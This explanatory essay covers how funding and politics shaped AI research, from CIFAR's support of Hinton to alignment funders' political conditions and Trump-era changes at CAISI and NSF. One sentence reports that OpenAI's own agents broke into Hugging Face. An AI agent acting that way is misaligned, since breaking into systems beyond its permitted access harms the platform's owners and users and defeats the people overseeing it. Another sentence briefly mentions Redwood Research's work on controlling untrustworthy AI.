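CIFAR, a private institute supported by governments and donors, opened in 1982. Its first program, on AI and robotics, did not favor neural networks. Toronto Global's *The Toronto Region AI Origin Story* notes that the program also helped attract Raymond Reiter and Hector Levesque, who worked on logic and knowledge representation and made Toronto a leading center for symbolic AI. The institute chose good people and let them choose their methods, much as ARPA's computing office had in the 1960s, but it had far less money and did not have to satisfy the military.

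Canada's research council for science and engineering, NSERC, also funded Hinton's work, according to *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024). NSERC's role gets less attention, perhaps because a national council giving grants to professors is a less interesting story than an institute backing an outsider. NSERC would have been important to any Canadian scientist who needed steady, modest funding.

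The work went slowly. Hinton told the Golden Goose Award that he and his colleagues had thought backpropagation "would solve everything", and they were puzzled when it didn't. Computers were too slow to train large networks, and small networks trained on few examples were not good enough for most practical uses. Hinton's wife died of cancer in 1994, leaving him with two small children, and he told Rothman that he had felt "dead in the water at forty-six". From 1998 to 2001 he was in London setting up a neuroscience unit at University College, which interrupted his Canadian support.

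Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI, told Onstad that Hinton's laboratory in the early 2000s was a group of about ten students who felt like outsiders with "a rare insight". Neural networks were out of fashion again, and Hinton said in Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024) that AI researchers had basically refused to let papers on them into their journals. If so, they rejected the papers because of the method, not because of Hinton's opinion of Reagan.

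### The 2004 program

In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, David Fleet and others persuaded CIFAR to start a program called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. It was meant to find out how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and to build machines that learn in similar ways. Hinton led it for about ten years.

Its early members, according to Sandusky, included Yann LeCun from New York University, Andrew Ng from Stanford, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung from MIT, Max Welling, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, Richard Zemel, Brendan Frey and Nando de Freitas. A summer school for 28 students followed in 2005. The field was so small that a regular meeting could connect a large share of the people who still believed in it, and students could learn training tricks that nobody had yet written down.

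CIFAR praises the program in its own histories but doesn't give its budget, so it is hard to compare with other programs. The budget was probably small by the standards of computer science. Hinton said of Canada's funding for basic research in general that "it's not very much money", but that funders gave it for curiosity-driven work. The program's members also had salaries and grants from elsewhere, which CIFAR's money supplemented.

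The results came five to eight years later. In 2009 two of Hinton's students, George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed, showed that a neural network could identify the sounds in speech slightly better than established methods. Google had the technology in Android phones by 2012. That year Hinton, Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky entered a network called AlexNet in a contest to classify photographs. It made errors on about 15 percent of the images, compared with about 25 percent for other systems.

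### Bell Laboratories and other rivals

Companies had supported neural networks through part of the lean period. LeCun, who had spent a year with Hinton in Toronto, joined Bell Laboratories in New Jersey in 1988. There he trained networks to read handwritten digits, first from postal codes and then from bank checks. By the end of the 1990s, machines using this work were reading more than a tenth of all checks in the United States. AT&T, which owned the laboratory, broke itself up in 1996, and the group scattered just as its product was succeeding. Corporate funding could be as unreliable as military funding, for reasons unrelated to the research or anyone's politics.

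Bell Laboratories also supported the main competitor to neural networks. Vladimir Vapnik, who had developed his theory of learning at the control institute in Moscow, arrived there around 1990. He and his colleagues developed support vector machines, which separate two classes of examples with the widest possible gap between them. These often did as well as neural networks on the small data sets of the time and were easier to train and analyze, so many researchers switched to them. A funder in 2000 could reasonably prefer them to neural networks.

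Some groups outside the CIFAR program reached results similar to Hinton's. Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland worked on deep networks throughout the 1990s and 2000s. Its networks, which ran on graphics processors as AlexNet did, won a traffic sign recognition contest in 2011, a year before AlexNet. DARPA also paid for some of LeCun's work in the 2000s, on a robot that learned from its own experience to recognize safe ground.

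### Did a refusal and a foreign patron save deep learning?

The claim holds only if Hinton would have stopped or achieved much less in the United States, and if nobody else would have done the work. There is little evidence for either. He had a professorship in Pittsburgh and colleagues who tolerated him, and several new federal programs were about to open. He might have had to present his research as target recognition, but teaching a computer to tell tanks from trucks is not very different from teaching it to tell cats from dogs.

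The timing of the breakthroughs also suggests that chips and data mattered more than Canadian funding. Hinton's team trained AlexNet with backpropagation, then 26 years old, on graphics processors that Nvidia had developed mainly for video games. The training images came from ImageNet, a large labeled collection assembled under Fei-Fei Li, who was by then at Stanford. Several groups were close to a similar breakthrough once they had these chips and images. Without them, another decade of Canadian grants would probably have produced more small networks, however clever.

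The better argument for CIFAR is that it supported neural network research in the years just before the hardware was ready. DARPA's 28-month program suited technology that was close to working, which neural networks were not. Someone had to keep training students while a sensible review panel would have preferred support vector machines, and small grants that required no quick results were well suited to this. Sutskever and Krizhevsky were in Toronto because Hinton was. If he had given up in the 1990s, the breakthrough might have come a few years later and from a different laboratory.

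The lack of conditions on this money seems to have mattered more than which country it came from. The System Development Foundation had offered Hinton much the same terms in the United States, with money that originally came from Air Force contracts, but it closed in 1988. An American civilian foundation that had lasted another 25 years might have served just as well.

### What refusing cost other people

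Norbert Wiener kept his chair at MIT when he turned down military work, and mathematics needed little equipment. Experimental AI is more expensive, so refusing military money could do more damage to the research. Benjamin Kuipers, an American AI researcher who became a Quaker and was a conscientious objector during the Vietnam War, describes his experience in the essay *Why Don't I Take Military Funding?* His doctoral thesis at MIT in the late 1970s was about how people form mental maps of places. When he looked for money to continue, the only interested agency wanted cruise missiles that could find their own way to a target.

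Kuipers switched to AI in medicine, which he funded with civilian money. That led to his best-known research, on predicting a physical system's behavior without exact numbers. Such a program doesn't need the size of a leaking bathtub or of the leak to work out that the water will either overflow or settle at a level where it drains as fast as it comes in. Years later he returned to maps, this time for robots, with support from civilian agencies. He spent decades as a professor in Texas and then Michigan, and he offers his career as evidence that a computer scientist can succeed without the Pentagon.

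His refusal delayed one line of research and probably helped to start another. Hinton moved to another country and kept working on the same subject. Both men could act on their principles because civilian funders were willing to support them and their work was good enough to merit it. A less established researcher who turned down the same money in 1980 might have left the field, and would have had little reason to write an essay about the decision.

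## What political conditions do private funders of alignment research set?

One of the largest private funders of alignment research has set political limits on the policy work it pays for, though private funders do not appear to choose technical researchers by party. This funder, Good Ventures, is a foundation that supplies much of the money from outside the AI companies. In 2024 it would not fund some kinds of right-of-center policy advocacy, but it became more open to doing so in October 2025. It also stopped funding several research topics and parts of the AI safety community in 2024, more because of reputation and trust than because of elections. Other donors kept some of that work going.

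### Who pays in 2026

Many alignment researchers work for the companies whose systems they study. Their salaries and computing come out of general research budgets, so the total is hard to estimate. In 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind the online forum LessWrong, guessed in an online discussion that about $400 million a year was spent on AI safety. He named the big AI companies as the main employers and funders apart from Open Philanthropy. Spending has grown a great deal since then.

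Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, advises wealthy donors on which grants to make. Its main donor is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to Coefficient's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

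The other established donors are much smaller. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommended $34.33 million in grants in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that about 86 percent of that went to AI. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) reports that SFF planned to give $20–40 million in 2026 and that Macroscopic Ventures, a newer donor, planned to give $100 million. It also reports that Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, directed more than $60 million in 2025. Some of these totals may include the same grants, so adding them could count money twice.

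Far larger donations may follow. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public on November 19, 2026, valued at $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. The company has separately promised 5 percent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that price, to a public benefit fund. Roughly half of Anthropic's employees take part in donation matching, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026), and one program for early hires added three dollars for every dollar they gave. OpenAI's foundation owns 26 percent of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion.

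Nobody yet knows how much of this will pay for alignment research. Anthropic says that its safety research will stay inside the company and that the fund is meant for other kinds of giving. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). But that figure covers every cause and assumes that OpenAI also lists its shares.

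### The published conditions

These funders' published conditions include little about applicants' opinions. Anthropic has ruled out using its fund's shares for lobbying or political giving in any country. SFF accepts charities from anywhere except nations considered adversarial to the United States. This is a mild political test of applicants because it depends on where they work, and American law would make some of those grants difficult anyway.

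Other conditions concern the work itself. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) invited proposals for about $10 million in grants from Astralis and Macroscopic Ventures. It starts from the view that AI development will go better if a wider range of democratic countries shapes it. Someone who wanted the United States alone to control the technology would have had little to propose, but the money was mainly for policy work. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its own service, to study models that anyone can download. This condition is about how useful the research is, and the company had an obvious interest in the results because it had just released two such models.

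### How progressive are alignment researchers?

Published rules can't show whether funders quietly prefer people who share their politics. The politics of the researchers themselves might give a hint.

In 2024 AE Studio, a software company that had recently taken up alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good. The company recruited almost everyone through posts on LessWrong and the movement's forum, and donated $40 to charity for each eligible response. About 55 percent of the researchers called themselves progressive to some extent, compared with about 80 percent of the effective altruists. Only four researchers and two effective altruists called themselves conservative. Many respondents wrote in unusual labels, which AE Studio grouped under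 "other".

People who read those forums and have 15 minutes for a survey may not be typical of the field. One critic, who had started the survey and given up, expected the respondents to be more junior and less involved than the term "alignment researcher" suggests, and thought many people would not answer a little-known company candidly, or at all. AE Studio replied with a list of respondents' employers, which included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and pointed out that about 80 percent of the researchers had funding. The company had also found that 18 percent of them helped to lead an alignment organization. It is therefore unlikely that most were hobbyists. But one respondent was enough to put an employer on the list, so the list doesn't show that the sample was balanced.

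Even in a random sample, 4 conservatives out of 125 would be compatible with a true share between about 1 and 8 percent. The field has also grown since 2024, and its politics may have changed.

Sampling problems probably can't fully explain why there were so few conservatives, but funders need not be the cause. Most of the researchers were under 30, and many had presumably found the subject through online communities with few conservatives. Testing whether funders preferred progressives would require comparing funded applicants with similar unfunded ones. AE Studio's data can't support that comparison, because the sample had only about 25 researchers without funding and four conservatives in all.

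AE Studio was more concerned about policy. It warned that a lack of conservatives could cause the kinds of problems documented in universities, especially as more of the community took up policy advocacy.

### Good Ventures narrows its giving

The best evidence about a private patron's political conditions comes from a public argument that began in 2024. Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of smaller areas, together less than 5 percent of its annual grants, and would not enter new ones in the near term. Berger, who passed on the news, gave one example of what it would not fund, which was research on digital minds (AI systems that might have experiences or interests of their own) and on whether they could deserve moral concern. Readers added wild animals and invertebrates such as farmed shrimp to the list. Berger apologized to the groups that were losing money and called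 such heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk".

Moskovitz publicly answered his critics at length. He thought "PR risk" was too narrow a description of his reasons. He wrote that money had come to feel almost unlimited, but controversial grants used up energy, attention and political influence, which were limited. Research on digital minds, for example, could lead people to think that fears about AI depended on machines becoming conscious. He said that he took the moral question seriously and hoped someone else would pay for the work.

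Moskovitz also felt responsible for what his money did. He no longer wanted to wake up to "somebody I personally loathe getting platformed" and find that he had paid for it. He objected especially to the norms of the rationalists, the community around LessWrong, who try to judge an idea separately from its associations and from the person who holds it. He thought this habit made room for fringe opinions that he did not want to support, even at other people's events.

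Digital minds research therefore lost funding more or less because of its topic, since Moskovitz saw value in the work but disliked what people would associate with it. With the rationalists, the objection was more to the people involved. Habryka complained that a group with the wrong associations could lose funding for all of its work, even in areas that Good Ventures still supported. Moskovitz partly agreed, replying that he had first tried to make finer distinctions but settled for broad cuts because he could not tell from a proposal which grants he would later regret.

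Neither test was about party. But Moskovitz is also a prominent Democratic donor, and Habryka later made a more partisan charge.

### Could conservatives get money?

Habryka wrote that, as far as he could piece together, Open Philanthropy did not want to fund anything "even slightly right of center in any policy work". He blamed Moskovitz's ties to the Democratic Party. He also warned that policy groups would avoid working with Republicans for fear of losing their grants, which would make AI a more partisan issue. Habryka described his comment as partly speculation, and he had a stake because Open Philanthropy had cut funding for some of his organization's programs. Another critic, who was more comfortable with funders playing politics, agreed and complained that even many of the "bipartisan" groups Open Philanthropy funded leaned left. That critic suggested counting the Republicans on their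 staffs.

After the November 2024 elections, Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance and policy at Open Philanthropy, said his team had been looking for right-of-center projects for years and regularly recommended them to donors. He said millions of dollars were available, perhaps tens of millions, but the team had found only a few projects that seemed likely to do enough to reduce catastrophic risks from AI.

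After a reader noticed that he had not mentioned Good Ventures, Muehlhauser confirmed that the foundation had told his team it was probably not the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy", without specifying which kinds. He described the limits as fuzzy but much narrower than Habryka had claimed. Good Ventures did fund work that involved Republicans, including the Horizon fellowships, which place technology experts in government.

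Good Ventures did set a political condition, though Habryka seems to have exaggerated it. Politics decided which donors funded a project if the foundation would have supported a more liberal group with an equally good plan. Whether politics also decided which projects went ahead depends on whether other donors could replace the foundation's money. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures still supplied about 95 percent of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced, in which case the others could hardly have filled the gap. Muehlhauser denied this, particularly for his own team, and Habryka conceded that the share might be much lower in AI policy.

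The shortage of good applicants is harder to interpret. AE Studio's survey partly supports Muehlhauser, because a field with so few conservatives would produce few conservative proposals even if every funder welcomed them. But conservatives who had heard that the field's main donor was closed to them had little reason to write proposals. Habryka also thought that Open Philanthropy's staff didn't know most of the people who could do such work.

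On October 1, 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures was again willing to support work on digital minds and would consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work, case by case. Open Philanthropy said this was not "a huge update", since it was by then working with more donors. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the funding it directed from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled in 2025.

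The announcement did not explain why Good Ventures changed its position. Republicans had controlled the White House and Congress since January, so anyone who wanted to influence American AI policy had a practical reason to work with conservatives. That seems at least as likely an explanation as a change in Moskovitz's own views.

### What happened to technical research

The argument about conservatives concerned policy groups. Most technical work has no obvious partisan side. Interpretability researchers, for example, try to explain a model's behavior from its internal workings, and a Democrat and a Republican could write the same study. Habryka and the other critics did not name any technical researcher who had lost a grant for being conservative.

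Technical researchers suffered more from the cuts to the rationalist community, because many of the people who had started the field belonged to it. Habryka named a number of researchers and organizations that he believed could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money for the work they thought most important. Several of them appear in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*:

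| Recipient | Recommended by SFF in 2025 | Part that depended on matching donations |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo | $2,035,000 | $500,000 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $1,607,000 | $1,392,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure, led by Habryka | $1,311,000 | $500,000 |
| John Wentworth, who does theoretical research | $258,000 | none |

Tallinn's money helped these groups much as the Air Force's had helped Whirlwind in 1951, but it was a far smaller source of backup funding. SFF's whole 2025 round came to about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety that year, and MIRI had to find other donors before it could collect most of its share.

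Exclusion from Open Philanthropy's funding was also less complete, or at least less permanent, than Habryka feared. He had guessed, with considerable uncertainty, that Redwood Research could no longer get a grant. Stan reports that by September 2026 Redwood, which works on methods for controlling untrustworthy AI systems, was operating on $36 million from Coefficient Giving. It was one of two organizations that OpenAI had brought in after OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

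### Freedom and fairness

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) responded to political division differently, by creating two grant tracks in 2024, one for freedom and one for fairness. Its *S-Process Tracks* (2026) explains that in today's politics some values are championed mainly by the left or mainly by the right. A panel that has to reach a bipartisan consensus may then neglect a value that would benefit everyone. SFF therefore gave each track its own reviewers, who particularly care about that track's value.

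SFF uses "freedom" to mean that people can pursue their own goals without arbitrary interference from those in power. In its 2026 call for applications, it asked for work for the freedom track on free speech, privacy, private property and the right of territories to govern themselves. It uses "fairness" to mean that morally arbitrary facts should not determine people's chances in life when this is avoidable. For the fairness track, it asked for work on AI monopolies, discrimination, and access to AI for most of the world's people. SFF says that neither track exists to support the left or the right in general.

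Applicants can ask for attention from either track or both, but reviewers in every track can evaluate every eligible application. In 2025 there were six main reviewers, three for fairness and three for freedom. Each reviewer estimated how valuable additional money would be to each applicant. Tallinn specified how much he wanted to defer to each reviewer, software combined these judgments into recommended grants, and he could make final adjustments. The announcement gives the totals by what applicants said they were targeting:

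| Declared target | Recommended in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither freedom nor fairness | $18.91 million | 55% |
| Both | $10.71 million | 31% |
| Fairness only | $3.6 million | 10% |
| Freedom only | $1.11 million | 3% |

These figures show applicants' aims, not their party affiliation. A group that opposes government surveillance might choose freedom yet be well to the left of most Democrats. The figures don't show SFF's preferences either, because fairness may have attracted more applications or better ones.

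Counting by reviewers gives almost the opposite impression. The freedom reviewers accounted for $13.99 million of the recommendations and the fairness reviewers for only $1.8 million. These totals are weak evidence of a preference for the right, because Survival and Flourishing Fund staff warn that reviewers crossed between tracks so much that the distinction became less meaningful.

MIRI received the freedom reviewers' largest recommendation, $1.56 million, even though its goal of stopping the development of superintelligent AI is not a standard conservative cause. The main reviewers recommended only $46,000. The low figure probably has nothing to do with politics, since two of the main reviewers, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI and would have had a conflict of interest.

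Individual grants are more informative about whether the right can get money. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, received a recommendation of $777,000. The main reviewers accounted for $402,000 of this and the freedom reviewers for $355,000, so the recommendation did not depend on the special track. This shows that a right-leaning policy group could get substantial support from one of the field's best-known donors, though one grant doesn't prove that SFF treats conservatives and progressives equally.

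### Donors as political targets

A donor's fear of political trouble can shape grants even when the donor has no objection to the applicant. In 2024 Moskovitz cited his "anxiety about potential retribution from our national political work" as an example of a burden he was willing to bear because he believed in the work. He was less sure about some other causes, such as insect welfare, and less willing to bear the burdens that came with them.

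Moskovitz had also learned that he could be blamed for a grant's indirect effects. In 2019 his foundation gave money to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's district attorney, and many people in the city blamed Moskovitz for backing Boudin. He wrote that he had not even voted for Boudin, and that a public statement had helped only a little. When someone suggested endowing an independent organization so that it could fund stranger projects, Moskovitz replied that he had once proposed the same thing. His staff had convinced him that the public would still hold him responsible.

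The exposure has probably increased since then. Olson reports that the Trump White House has sharply criticized effective altruism, with which Anthropic's founders and some of its employees have close ties. Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, circulated a 2010 post by Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, that compared how bad an adult's death is with how bad an infant's is. Good Ventures also has a lot to protect outside AI. Reid (2026) reports in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving have committed $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028 to programs recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator focused on global health.

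Election spending makes it harder for donors to stay out of party politics. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the committee had gone a quarter without new donations, and committees that favor AI safety had become a major source of campaign money. This money pays for campaigns, not research. But if the same people fund both, a politician who has lost a race to pro-safety advertising may see little difference between the advertisers and the scientists.

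Many of these donors also have a financial interest in AI. Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested early in Anthropic. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both men's wealth depends heavily on AI, as does that of donors who work at the AI companies. At least some of these donors still fund critics of the industry. Tallinn supports MIRI, although the halt to advanced AI that it wants would presumably cost him a lot of money. Muehlhauser also published examples of Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees criticizing the leading AI companies, though he had to withdraw two names because the organization had never funded their publication.

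The risk of a crash in AI companies' value is harder to dismiss, and a crash would hurt most of these patrons at once. One person Chen consulted asked an AI model to estimate the chance that the leading companies would lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. The model's estimate was 10 percent, and the person would have guessed higher.

Habryka's organization has built Lightcone Commons to reduce reliance on any single donor. It lets donors share expert evaluators and split the cost of grants without committing money in advance, and it has completed its first round. An applicant whom one donor finds politically awkward can now seek funding from several others in one place. This will help much less in a crash if the other donors also made their money from AI.

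## How have governments' politics affected alignment research since 2025?

Since 2025, political decisions in Washington have hurt the US government's AI testing center much more than alignment research as a whole. The Trump administration took "safety" out of the center's name and pushed out a new director, reportedly because of his previous employer. It also canceled more than a thousand research grants because of their subjects, though few of the known cancellations concerned alignment. Companies and private donors pay for most alignment research, so federal officials have had limited power over it.

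### Taking out the word "safety"

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in November 2023, at President Joe Biden's direction. The institute later reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on research and testing, which NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called the first of their kind.

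The AI Safety Institute was in trouble within weeks of Donald Trump's return to office. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", Axios (2025) reported. The institute's staff had not been invited. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced that month that she would step down, according to NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*. The staff also expected to lose their jobs. That threat probably had more to do with the institute's age than its subject, because the administration was dismissing recent hires across the government, and they made up most of the institute's staff. The institute narrowly escaped the worst cuts.

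The wording of the institute's research agreements with outside scientists is better evidence of hostility to an idea. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a reprint of a WIRED report, describes a new version from 2025. That version dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of members and added a request to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". It also left out work on labeling AI-made content and tracing where content came from.

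"Fairness" and "ideological bias" can describe much the same research. A test that compares a model's answers to matched questions about two groups works the same way whether the groups are women and men or Democrats and Republicans. A researcher could keep the method and change the groups, much as Soviet engineers kept computer "memory" but called it "storage". Researchers who labeled AI-made content could not adapt their work this way, because the new agreement did not replace that topic with a similar one.

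In May 2025 officials were planning to rename the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). In June they announced a name without "safety" in it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). But he still wanted the center to evaluate commercial AI systems, and at his confirmation hearing he had praised NIST's work on AI, according to Fortune (2025). He seems to have objected more to what "safety" had come to mean under Biden than to the testing.

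Testing became much more important to the administration in the spring of 2026. Anthropic had withheld a model called Mythos from the public, and models of its kind could find software flaws very quickly. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes how the White House, which had set out to free AI from government constraints, prepared to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models for CAISI to review. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* points out that this closely resembled the arrangement under Biden. Testing had become respectable again because it was useful for security, much as weapons programs had once made cybernetics respectable in the Soviet Union.

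The public soon learned less about the results, however. In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026). The center had published more than 40 by then. Trump had signed an executive order on June 2 that moves evaluations toward a classified process run by national security agencies, and the officials were waiting to carry it out. The case for secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed report on how well a model can hack might help attackers. But secrecy also spares officials and companies embarrassing findings, and outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more.

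The center has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

### The canceled grants

In April 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF) canceled 1,041 research grants. NSF (2025) said it was ending awards that no longer fit its priorities, including those on diversity, environmental justice and misinformation. It argued that efforts to widen participation in science should not favor some groups over others, and that research on combating misinformation could be used to infringe on protected speech. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting office, called the grants wasteful. Several people told Nextgov/FCW that DOGE had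 driven the cancellations (*NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education*, 2025).

NSF did not accuse the researchers of poor work or of breaking any rules, and it refused appeals, saying there was no accusation to dispute. Poor results are therefore much easier to rule out as the reason for the lost funding than in the case of the perceptron or the Illinois laboratory. *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* (2026) gives the example of GenderMag, a method for finding software features that work less well for some users because of gender. NSF had approved the project's latest annual report a few weeks before it withdrew the money.

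Nobody seems to have published a count of how many of the canceled grants were for AI. The closest figure is for NSF's computing directorate, which lost 85 grants worth $44.6 million, according to Grant Witness' *NSF Summary*. That was about 8 percent of the grants canceled in April. Some of the 85 may have had nothing to do with AI, and other directorates may have lost AI projects too.

The known examples are projects on how people use AI or are deceived by it, not alignment research. *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation* (Myers, 2025) mentions a planned tool for detecting AI-made videos and photos. IBJ's *Federal science cuts roil university labs* mentions a study of how AI could reduce bias in medical information. Casey Fiesler lost a grant for work on AI literacy and suspected that the word "misinformation" in its summary was the reason, according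 to The New York Times' *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards* (2025).

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, drew up a list of suspect NSF grants in October 2024 and released the full database in February 2025. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz-Led Investigation Uncovers $2 Billion in Woke DEI Grants at NSF* accused the more than 3,400 grants, worth $2.05 billion, of promoting diversity programs or "neo-Marxist" propaganda. According to ProPublica, Cruz's aides had searched project descriptions for 699 terms, including "women" and "segregation". Astral Codex Ten's *Only About 40% Of The Cruz "Woke Science" Database Is Woke Science* checked a random sample and found that most of the grants did not match the committee's description.

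Thimons (2025), in *Tidy Tuesday*, compared Cruz's list with the April cancellations:

| Part of NSF | Grants canceled | On Cruz's list | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All directorates | 1,041 | 469 | 45% |
| STEM education | 416 | 190 | 46% |
| Computing | 85 | 29 | 34% |
| Biological sciences | 45 | 37 | 82% |

NSF clearly canceled grants on Cruz's list more often than others. Those grants accounted for 45 percent of the canceled money, but their total value was only about 6 percent of NSF's budget over four years (roughly $9 billion a year), a rough comparison because not all of that budget goes to research grants. Still, the list was a poor guide to whether NSF would cancel a particular grant. More than half of the canceled grants were not on it, and NSF canceled only about one in seven of those that were. It was a worse guide to the computing cuts than to most others, perhaps because many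 of the canceled computing grants dealt with misinformation and deepfakes, which Cruz's aides had not been looking for.

In June 2025 a federal court in California issued an injunction that led NSF to restore some awards. NSF kept cancelling awards on a smaller scale, and Grant Witness (2026) counted 19 new cancellations in April and May 2026. The White House also dismissed NSF's entire board in April 2026, while the agency had no director, according to Times Higher Education's *National Science Foundation's future in doubt after board cull* (2026).

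Computer scientists may lose more from a plan with no obvious connection to anyone's opinions than from the cancellations. NSF intends to move $500 million meant for grants in computing, engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences to an unnamed White House initiative, according to a Nature report cited in the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of July 20, 2026* (2026). That is more than ten times what the computing directorate lost in the cancellations, though several other fields would share the loss.

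NSF's program on AI safety has closed too. It had awarded $10.9 million with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* page now lists it as archived. Funding programs often close after a few rounds, and no evidence has emerged that politics ended this one. In 2026 NSF and DARPA were planning a joint program that included interpretability, and Granted AI describes that program as framed around national security.

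### Four days in April

Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, became director of CAISI on Monday, April 20, 2026. The White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's anonymous sources said officials were worried about his time at Anthropic, which had been fighting the administration for months. One source also said some senior White House staff had not heard about the choice in advance.

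The Commerce Department said only that it had decided to go in a different direction. Mitchell reports that Burns was still being onboarded, as most people are in their first week, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to.

If the Post's sources are right, the White House judged Burns by his ties to Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, wrote that Burns was "bumped because of his association with Anthropic" after giving up valuable stock in the company and moving across the country. A director who still owned that stock would have had a plain conflict of interest when testing Anthropic's models. Senior officials may also have been annoyed that nobody had consulted them, but they would probably have forgiven that if the candidate had come from a company they liked.

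His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, so his past was unlikely to worry the White House. He resigned in July after about three months. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) but gave no reason (Collins, 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*). His departure is therefore weak evidence of anything political. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

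The center still had no permanent head in November, when the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, wrote that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or tone down the center's findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more money, which it needs because it receives only $10 million a year. The critics' fear is now hard to check because the center has stopped publishing.

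CAISI continued to review models under Fall after Burns was removed, but the removal may hurt recruitment. Many people who know how to test the most advanced models learned at a few companies, and anyone at Anthropic now has reason to expect that a government job could end within days.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Burns lost his job over a dispute that began when the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The government refused any restrictions. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, then declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security", a label more often associated with suppliers that might let an adversary into government systems.

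Anthropic had limited how its work could be used, much as Norbert Wiener did when he refused to send Boeing his paper. The Pentagon disliked Anthropic's terms, but it went further than buying from another supplier. Valerie Wirtschafter said on a Brookings podcast that the dispute was obviously about politics. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had been accusing Anthropic of being "woke" for months. The company had also opposed the administration's effort to override state AI laws and had donated to political committees on the other side.

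Personal dislike between negotiators also seems to have contributed to the Pentagon dispute, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Such dislike could have arisen even between people who voted the same way.

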